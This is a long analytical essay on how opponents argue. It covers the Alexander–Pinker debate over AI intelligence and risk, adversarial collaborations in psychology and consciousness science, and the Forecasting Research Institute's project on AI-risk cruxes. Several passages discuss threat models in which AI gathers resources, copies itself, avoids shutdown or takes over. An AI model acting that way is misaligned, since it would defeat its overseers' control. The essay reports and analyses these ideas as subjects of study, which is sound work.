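Alexander and Pinker were also addressing slightly different questions. Alexander complained about how Pinker had treated "us", including by sharing other people's attacks. Pinker denied having called Alexander himself names, so both could be right. Alexander's summary that Pinker used "every other dirty attack he can think of" does not help settle the matter, because it is also an insult. Judging the wider complaint would require collecting the posts that Pinker wrote or shared and counting how many made claims about AI and how many only belittled people.

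*Steven Pinker*, a web page of quotations, reproduces an earlier passage in which Alexander told people who had lost respect for Pinker over AI to stop asking whether he deserved it. Alexander advised them to treat Pinker as a source of arguments, keeping the good ones and discarding the rest. This is sensible advice for people with time to evaluate arguments. But in 2026 Alexander was worried about Pinker's effect on "mass discourse", where many people may hear that a view is ridiculous and never look at the reasons for it.

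### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Pinker's oldest objection is to treating intelligence as a quantity of power. In the version that Alexander quotes and answers, Pinker says that people who fear AI extrapolate this quantity from animals to dull humans, smart humans, and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

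Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He thinks AI will eventually surpass human intelligence as this continues. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just below the human level.

Alexander also uses Pinker's own views about people against him. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and summarise this tendency with a statistic called *g*. Pinker has defended *g* as a useful measure of differences between people. Alexander cites research that found a similar pattern in rats, non-human primates and birds. He says AI models show it too, since the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

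Pinker had answered part of this in 2022, after Sarah Constantin, another blogger, asked that July why *g* couldn't extend beyond the human range. He replied in Aaronson (2022), *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that *g* is "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a supercar.

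The car comparison also shows a weakness in Alexander's evidence about AI. Cars made in 2020 have better engines and radios than cars made in 1950, although neither improvement caused the other. GPT-6 could likewise be better than GPT-2 at both translation and sonnets because developers worked on both. Alexander's better evidence is that models often acquired such skills without specific training in them. This is easier to explain if some common ability was growing than if each skill needs its own mechanism.

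But Alexander doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity to show that AI could be dangerous. A system that was much better than people at programming, persuasion, planning and biology could do enormous harm even if those abilities had nothing in common. Pinker is right that a high score on one task doesn't guarantee a high score on another, but it doesn't follow that people will stay ahead on the tasks that matter. Aaronson made a similar point in 2022, when he asked what would happen once machines could do everything important much better than people.

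Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. In the first 2022 exchange, Aaronson asked him to imagine a computer simulation of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that scientists would still have to build particle accelerators and run clinical trials, which faster thinking would not speed up.

If a hypothetical research project spends 80% of its time on experiments and 20% on thinking, thinking a thousand times faster would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast, since 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/1000) ≈ 1.25. If experiments take only 5% of the time, the project would become almost 20 times as fast. Pinker's limit could therefore be severe in drug testing and almost absent in mathematics or much of computer science. AI research falls in between, because researchers have to train models to test ideas but can run many tests at once.

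Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If every extra part of a theory multiplies the number of candidates by ten, a search that is a thousand times faster can handle only three more parts (10³ = 1,000). Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those possibilities, and that the extra speed would add to that talent. This seems right, and it leaves experiments as the main limit.

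Alexander's argument about successive GPT models doesn't include an estimate of when AI will overtake people. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. Someone could accept Alexander's conclusion about the direction and still expect the change to take decades.

### What later models showed

Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to the two already on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. He now points out that GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, that GPT-5 could solve harder ones, and that an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

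Alexander was right about the simple problems, but he describes Pinker's forecast as firmer than it was. He says Pinker "guessed that it wouldn't" happen, leaving out the word "perhaps". Pinker gave no probability, so nobody can say exactly how much the result should count against him. If Alexander had given a 90% chance that the mistakes would disappear and Pinker had given 30%, the result should shift the odds towards Alexander's view by a factor of three. If Pinker had given 5%, the factor would be 18.

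Alexander is less fair when he also says that, at each stage, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. In 2022 Pinker expected better gadgets and wrote that artificial systems can exceed natural ones while working differently. He also said in advance that avoiding the old mistakes would not show that a model was approaching general intelligence. His stated reason for doubt has held up less well. He thought that language models lacked a model of the world and that vast training data could at best make up for this.

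Aaronson expected people to know much more by the end of the decade, possibly including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. Four years later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People also use Claude to write software and ordinary prose. Pinker could describe the proof as the work of another very good gadget, but a view that assigns a separate intelligence to every goal gives little reason to expect one system to do all three.

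These successes don't show that size alone was enough. Pinker had asked whether engineers should enlarge language models or add other mechanisms, and developers have since done both, adding training in step-by-step reasoning and access to software tools, for example. Mathematical proofs also don't test Pinker's claim about experiments, because a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for experimental results.

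Pinker's 2023 statement is harder to judge. In an interview, he noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander answers with a chart of progress since then. But whether the improvement is exponential depends on the measure. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every year, they are improving exponentially by that measure, but their scores on a fixed test may rise by only a few points.

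### Evidence that could change their minds

In July 2022 Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He wrote that anyone can define those powers and would recognise them, but nobody can get them by scaling up the effects of steroids. He added that a sceptic who met a real Superman would not refuse to use the word. In effect, he was saying that he would believe in superintelligence if he saw it. By then it might be too late for precautions, so he would need to name an earlier sign.

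Aaronson asked Pinker whether he predicted that machines would not surpass people at everything important for thousands of years, or whether he thought this might happen this century but that such machines would still be only tools. The first answer is a forecast that rapid progress could undermine. The second makes capability almost irrelevant and leaves the question of whether people could control the machines.

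Alexander's forecast that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6 can also turn out wrong, but testing it would do little to settle the disagreement, because Pinker expects AI to improve too and could call GPT-9 a better gadget. They would learn more by asking outsiders to choose 20 skills that developers had not trained a new model to perform. Improvement at nearly all of them would support Alexander's belief in a common ability, while improvement at only a few would support Pinker. They could bet on how many skills would improve, which would meet Pinker's demand for a verifiable prediction.

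### Goals, electricity and the odds of extinction

Even a very intelligent AI is a threat only if it does things people don't want. Pinker warned in 2022 against imagining that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a LessWrong discussion of the exchange, a commenter who admired Pinker's books said Pinker had missed the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument to Ngo in 2021.

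Another reply suggested that Pinker might not have read about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. But Pinker had made a similar point in his essay, writing that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and have to come from outside. The two sides therefore share a premise but disagree about whether a system with a harmless goal would take dangerous steps to reach it. The question was still open for Pinker in November 2026, when *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) listed whether intelligence brings a desire for power among the topics of Shermer's podcast with him.

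*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire in which Robbins judges both men's long pieces in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and briefly summarizes their positions. According to Robbins, Alexander thinks a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. Pinker takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Like LeCun's confidence that nobody would build unsafe AI, this disagreement is partly about what people will do. Evidence could come from how readily companies and governments already let AI run systems without supervision.

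Pinker opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the extinction ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. He reported Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins). He has a point, since nobody can calculate them from a record of past cases. But he also explained Alexander's figure by saying it was higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, with a link to a betting market, a comparison he could make only because Alexander had given a number.

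Numbers would also help with Pinker's older complaint about chains of dubious assumptions. Suppose extinction requires five steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, the top of Alexander's range. If each step has a 50% chance, the result is only about 3%. (This leaves out other ways AI could cause a disaster.) Pinker and Alexander could identify the steps they disagree about most, which would be more useful than arguing about whether the final figure is absurd.

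They also argued about whether AI can suffer, which has little to do with whether it will escape control. By Robbins's account, Pinker called concern about AI suffering "depraved". Alexander cited a "pain vector" inside a model and compared sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthesia. Both remarks imply that the other side is morally blind, and Pinker's seems to conflict with his own advice to attack ideas, not people.

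### Whether the challenge helped

Robbins thinks Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This agreement is substantial but limited. Robbins also says that Alexander wants restrictions on computing power and sees only two futures, one where alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Such a ban would go much further than Pinker's safeguards, which include making companies liable for harm.

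The agreement on danger also predated the exchange. Pinker wrote in 2022 that he was "all for safety" and named mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception as real risks of AI. In 2026 he still regarded intelligence as a mechanism, and Alexander still expected larger models to keep getting smarter. The exchange made their positions easier to compare, but there is little sign that it changed either man's view of the main question.

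The exchange got Pinker to write at length and both men to address specific quotations. Alexander's insults may have helped, since Pinker began his open letter by answering the challenge and named the first part of his essay after Alexander's taunt. But Alexander's quotations would have been just as relevant without the talk of honour. Both men spent time on the duel and on who had insulted whom, and Alexander says he received a great many offers from podcasters and debating societies to host the fight. Robbins complains that the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they were arguing about.

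Pinker has also discussed AI without a public challenge. His 2022 exchange with Aaronson grew out of emails. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania describes another email discussion and says that talking to Pinker and Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". Neither Alexander nor Pinker had reported such a shift. Hanania may have been easy to persuade, though, because he had already been writing about why greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns.

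Pinker might have written his essay anyway, because AI had become a much bigger political issue by the autumn of 2026. Or he might have ignored a gentler request, in which case provoking him was worth wasting some paragraphs. One case isn't enough to tell which is true, because nobody knows how Pinker would have responded if Alexander had politely emailed him the same quotations.

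## Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Alexander and Pinker each chose which evidence to discuss and judged for himself what it showed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought scientists often argue just as badly. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book with him, Kahneman used the term "angry science" for the usual round of critiques, replies and rejoinders, in which people attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side and then declare total victory. Kahneman preferred adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together before anyone knows the result.

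### How the method works

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman says he first experienced the practice about 40 years earlier, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Most of their experiments on visual perception worked, but they disagreed about the role of attention in the results.

A later project shows the steps more clearly. Many people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig claimed that the error disappears when researchers ask how many women out of a group fit each description. Kahneman disagreed, and they tested the claim together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes their work.

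The opponents first settle exactly what they disagree about. Kahneman advises starting with what both sides accept. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning both groups added together, so he proposed the wordings "and are" and "who are". Kahneman accepted Hertwig's prediction for "who are" but not for "and are", which narrowed the dispute.

Each side then writes down which results it expects and which would count against its view. A neutral arbiter can settle arguments about the design and help run the study, as Barbara Mellers did here. Everyone publishes the results together, and the two sides can write separate interpretations if they still disagree.

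Asking about numbers of people did not remove the error by itself, whichever wording the researchers used. When they also took out the filler questions, the error disappeared with Hertwig's two wordings. Hertwig and Kahneman now had a single set of findings, though they still explained them differently.

The three also suggested rules for others. Anyone tempted to write a critique should first consider proposing joint research. The arbiter should have the casting vote on where to publish, and the team should warn journal editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet. That warning makes sense because any large change could force opponents to renegotiate a text they have only just agreed on.

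### What participants say

Kahneman did not expect the method to convert anyone. The published version of his lecture opens with his remark that "People don't change their minds". Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and 29 people from 13 of the projects answered. Three of the 29 had been arbiters.

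About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One person in the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so the 34% may include people who thought only their opponent had moved. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had come closer to them. Five thought their opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said the results favoured the opponent. People whose theories did well may have been keener to reply, but some participants probably also judged the results in their own favour.

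Most participants thought the work was better than their other publications, and none thought it was worse. They had to justify choices that a like-minded team would have accepted without discussion. One said that both sides had to agree at the start on what a good project looked like, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected. Another found the usual exchange of article, comment and reply much more confrontational than working together.

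The main drawback was how long the projects took, because opponents argued at length over definitions and methods. One participant was anxious at first because the colleague who proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". Most participants reported little or no personal conflict, perhaps because arbiters dealt with it early. Some arbiters paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side in separate email threads. Of the 29 participants, 27 would do it again, though nine of them would do so only under particular conditions.

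These answers come from volunteers who had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues knew of one collaboration that had broken down, but nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The true share could be anywhere from about 11%, if none of the 58 people who didn't answer had seen beliefs change, to 78%, if all of them had.

Self-reports are another problem because people may misremember what they used to believe, and some of the projects dated from the 1990s. Tetlock and Clark have also promoted the method, and they took part in one of the projects they surveyed. Future surveys should ask participants for their probabilities before the data come in and again afterwards, as Kestin and Soares did with their audience at Harvard.

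### A test of two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers had a particular reason to try adversarial collaboration, because an experiment's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, found this in a review of more than 400 experiments. The article also describes how a charitable foundation brought rival theorists together in Seattle in 2018, and the group that became the Cogitate Consortium began designing experiments to compare two of their theories.

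According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast, which starts with a brief burst of activity called ignition. In integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi starts from features that every experience has, such as unity, and asks what kind of physical network could produce them. Its supporters think the best candidate lies mainly towards the back of the brain.

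*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out predictions that supporters of two competing theories of consciousness had endorsed. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results, from 256 participants. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the teams recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

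| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction about location | The prefrontal cortex holds information about what the person sees | The back of the brain holds most of it, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing |
| Result | It held the type of image, but mostly not which way a face was turned | The back held both, and the prefrontal cortex added nothing |
| Prediction about timing | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts |
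| Result | Only the first burst | Lasting activity at some electrodes, but information about which way a face was turned faded |
| Prediction about connections | Brief synchrony between the front and the areas that respond to faces or objects | Lasting synchrony between areas at the back |
| Result | Absent on the planned measure, present on one added later | Brief at most |

The missing second burst was the biggest problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern in the planned analysis. Many of them had responded when the image appeared, and the same analysis found the full pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, so poor sensitivity probably doesn't explain the absence.

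The biggest problem for IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony. This evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

IIT's successes also deserve somewhat less weight. Its supporters risked little by predicting the location, because the plan did not classify that prediction as critical to their theory. The timing prediction had to hold for only one feature of the image, and 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted.

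The project's leaders presented the first results in New York in June 2023, at an event with rock music and a large chart of passes and failures. IIT had slightly more passes, and the audience reacted as if it had won, although the leaders insisted that there was no winner. Kahneman, who had advised them, had warned that when opponents face an unwelcome result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they explain it away.

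Melanie Boly, who supports IIT, said on stage that the results corroborated its claim about the back of the brain. She thought limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene joked that he was following Kahneman's advice and stressed the burst that did appear. He later suggested that the second burst was missing because participants' minds had wandered from the image before it disappeared.

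A published response from supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the study confirmed several key predictions. It adds that participants could clearly see every image, so the study couldn't test the theory's central claims about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

Parts of this defense predate the results. Dehaene had preferred the project's other experiment, which compares images that people notice with images they miss. The protocol had also predicted a second burst only "if this offset is consciously detected", meaning if the person noticed the image disappear. But participants had to respond only to particular target images, so the experiment did not directly record whether they noticed the disappearance. Opponents can prevent a failed prediction from being excused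 this way by identifying every condition in the prediction and measuring whether it holds.

### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, while the study was under review, 124 experts signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The New York Times (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau helped to write it. Lau had been at the Seattle workshop, but the group left out the type of theory he favours because they could not find predictions that separated it from workspace theory. He later gave the study a negative review for the journal *Nature* and posted the review online.

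The critics said that no one could falsify IIT's core claims with current technology. They also objected that the theory might imply that plants are slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental parts. Ferrante and colleagues largely accept this last objection. They write that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where and when each process happens in the brain. A theorist could revise those claims and keep the core.

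The objection would have been just as strong without the word "pseudoscience", which turned a dispute about one experiment into one about whether IIT's supporters were doing science at all. The replies were hostile too. Tononi and his colleagues wrote that the letter had "much fervor and little fact", and that a later commentary by its authors "attempts damage control". The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the letter an attempted "scientific excommunication" in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?*.

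Christof Koch, who supports IIT and worked on the study, thinks its results prompted the letter. Seth thinks the cause was broader frustration in a field with too many imprecise theories. Either way, the agreement covered only the people who had joined the project and gave everyone else no reason to accept the test.

Neither the letter nor the experiment seems to have changed the theorists' minds. Lau told The New York Times that he didn't think the study's challenges had affected the theories. But the collaboration produced a public dataset and a list of failed predictions that supporters of both theories had endorsed beforehand. Seth thought the most one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds". Surveying consciousness researchers before and after publication would have shown whether they did.

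### Political rigidity and an AI assistant

A dispute in political psychology ended with agreement on the results but not on what they meant. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked whether conservatives, or extremists on the left or right, are slower to change their beliefs. They listed 44 measures of rigidity and used the only one everyone accepted, which was how far people move towards a claim after seeing evidence for it. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives and extremists both moved slightly less than others. The differences were tiny, at most about 1.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100 for a typical difference in ideology or extremism. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter, and accepted that some scholars would see support for the theory that conservatives are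 more rigid, while others would see no meaningful difference between left and right.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to organise a dispute about how people perceive minorities. The models extracted each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces in a display, and did so even more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in the participants' own community. After seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence about the key hypotheses. The project had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show whether the models helped.

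### What the method needs

Above all, the opponents need a test that both sides accept and can run soon. The consciousness project took seven years from the first meeting to publication, even though the equipment already existed. If the decisive evidence is decades away, the opponents can list their predictions but can't yet find out which side is right.

When theories explain very different things, the only experiment on which they all make predictions may concern a side issue. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in another consciousness collaboration. The paper's solution is to run several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and to have theorists say how confident they are in each prediction.

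Those confidence levels also show how much a test can settle. A result is weak evidence about who is right if both sides gave it similar chances, as in the Olympiad bet. Opponents who notice this in advance can look for a better experiment.

Opponents also have to be willing to be shown wrong. Participants in the survey advised choosing an adversary carefully, involving an arbiter whom both sides trust, and agreeing in writing to publish the results whatever they are. People who suspect that their theory is weak have reason to refuse to take part. If they do, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of the theory, though its leading defenders could then say that the test didn't represent their view.

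Some disputes about alignment could meet these conditions. For example, optimists and pessimists about human oversight could plant flaws in an AI system's work, agree on how many reviewers must catch, and have a neutral team run the test within months. Catching enough flaws would not show that people could oversee a system far more capable than themselves, so both sides would need to say beforehand how much the result should change their views on that question. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano over AI takeoff offers fewer early tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk used forecasts instead of a laboratory experiment.

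## The Forecasting Research Institute's project with sceptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict the future. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By Hadshar's count, 89 of them were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The institute gave participants incentives to argue persuasively and forecast accurately.

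The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for other dangers, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Neither group changed the other's views much.

Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that people wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on. FRI responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and the journal *Risk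 Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

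FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra work. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk.

Most of the discussion took place on a forum that FRI set up for the project. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. They also stepped in on the forum a few times when exchanges became combative.

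The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

Six of the 11 people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to respond. Those three people account for 38 of the group's total fall of 55 percentage points, so most of the fall was not a concession to the sceptics. The median fell only because the person in the middle, who was one of the three, went from 25% to 20%. Another of the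 six did credit discussions in the project, which had made them put more weight on futures where AI takes over without killing everyone straight away.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%, by a participant who had become worried about a period in which AI has growing control over people but isn't yet clearly superior to them.

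### Measuring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. They also asked for an hour's work on four more careful questions. All but one of the questions concerned events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

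They scored each question by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer. Call the catastrophe U and the event C. The formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the person's estimate of the risk if the event happens, and D measures how far an estimate has moved from an old value *p* to a new value *q*:

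D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms are to base 10. D comes from a common way of scoring forecasters, which takes the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If *q* is the right probability, D is the average improvement in score from using *q* instead of *p*.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to about 15.7%, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by probability, has to equal her current 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%).

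| | Chance | Alice's new estimate | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 35% | 28% | 0.00797 |
| It doesn't happen | 65% | 15.7% | 0.00267 |

The value of the question to Alice is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045. The most any question could be worth to her is 0.217, the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question is therefore worth about 2.1% of the maximum, which would have made it one of the best questions in the project for the concerned group.

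A question has no value of information (VOI) if neither answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. For example, participants considered whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25% in either case. Every ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the VOI is 0.

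Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms partly because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. But the raw formula scores the second rise nearly nine times as high as the first. Dividing each score by its maximum makes the first rise count about six times as much as the second, so the percentage of the maximum is the better figure for comparing the two groups.

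### The cruxes they found

| Event by 2030 | Value to the concerned group (% of maximum) | Value to the sceptics (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid being switched off | 1.35% | 0.90% |
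| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| US law requires developers to test AI before release | 0% | 0% |

These are medians, and individuals often had better questions of their own. The best question was worth about 5% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

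Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. The five alignment researchers are Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, and the first four took part in the 2021 conversations. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might not be a reason to change his or her own.

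This need not be tribal. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. But it makes questions about whether they will do so useless for ending the dispute. The question of whether the researchers would halve their estimates was the most likely to push the groups further apart. They probably won't, in which case the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the sceptics' views would not change.

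The question about replication and shutdown did the most to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach that finding by the end of 2030. The median sceptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The table shows the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

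| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a probability of about 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would therefore be expected to reduce the 23-point disagreement by about one point. On the project's logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

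Even that one point depends on Yael being wrong about the evaluators. If Yael's 31.5% chance of the finding is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible estimates average to the present one. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. The question narrows the disagreement mainly because the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without the finding. The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if the evaluators made the finding, but they think that unlikely.

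Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Neither group's median member would learn anything from whether AI becomes a partisan issue in the United States, or from whether AI writes academic review articles and bestselling apps on its own. Whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was informative for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. The bet on growth that Christiano and Yudkowsky considered might have left observers just as divided.

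### A longer horizon

The groups were much closer when they considered a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
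| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The figures are medians, so the periods don't add up to the totals.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked this out as one of the most thought-provoking results. That result, however, combines two changes to the original question that had different effects. Adding milder disasters while keeping the 2100 deadline raised the sceptics' estimate from about one in 800 to about one in 13, but the gap between the groups grew from 20 percentage points to 27. The longer horizon then reduced the gap to 10 points.

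Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. The groups differed over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

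Many sceptics also considered their own risk estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% risk is "a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. For sceptics who think this way, the disagreement about probability may matter less to policy than its size suggests.

### Why so few people moved

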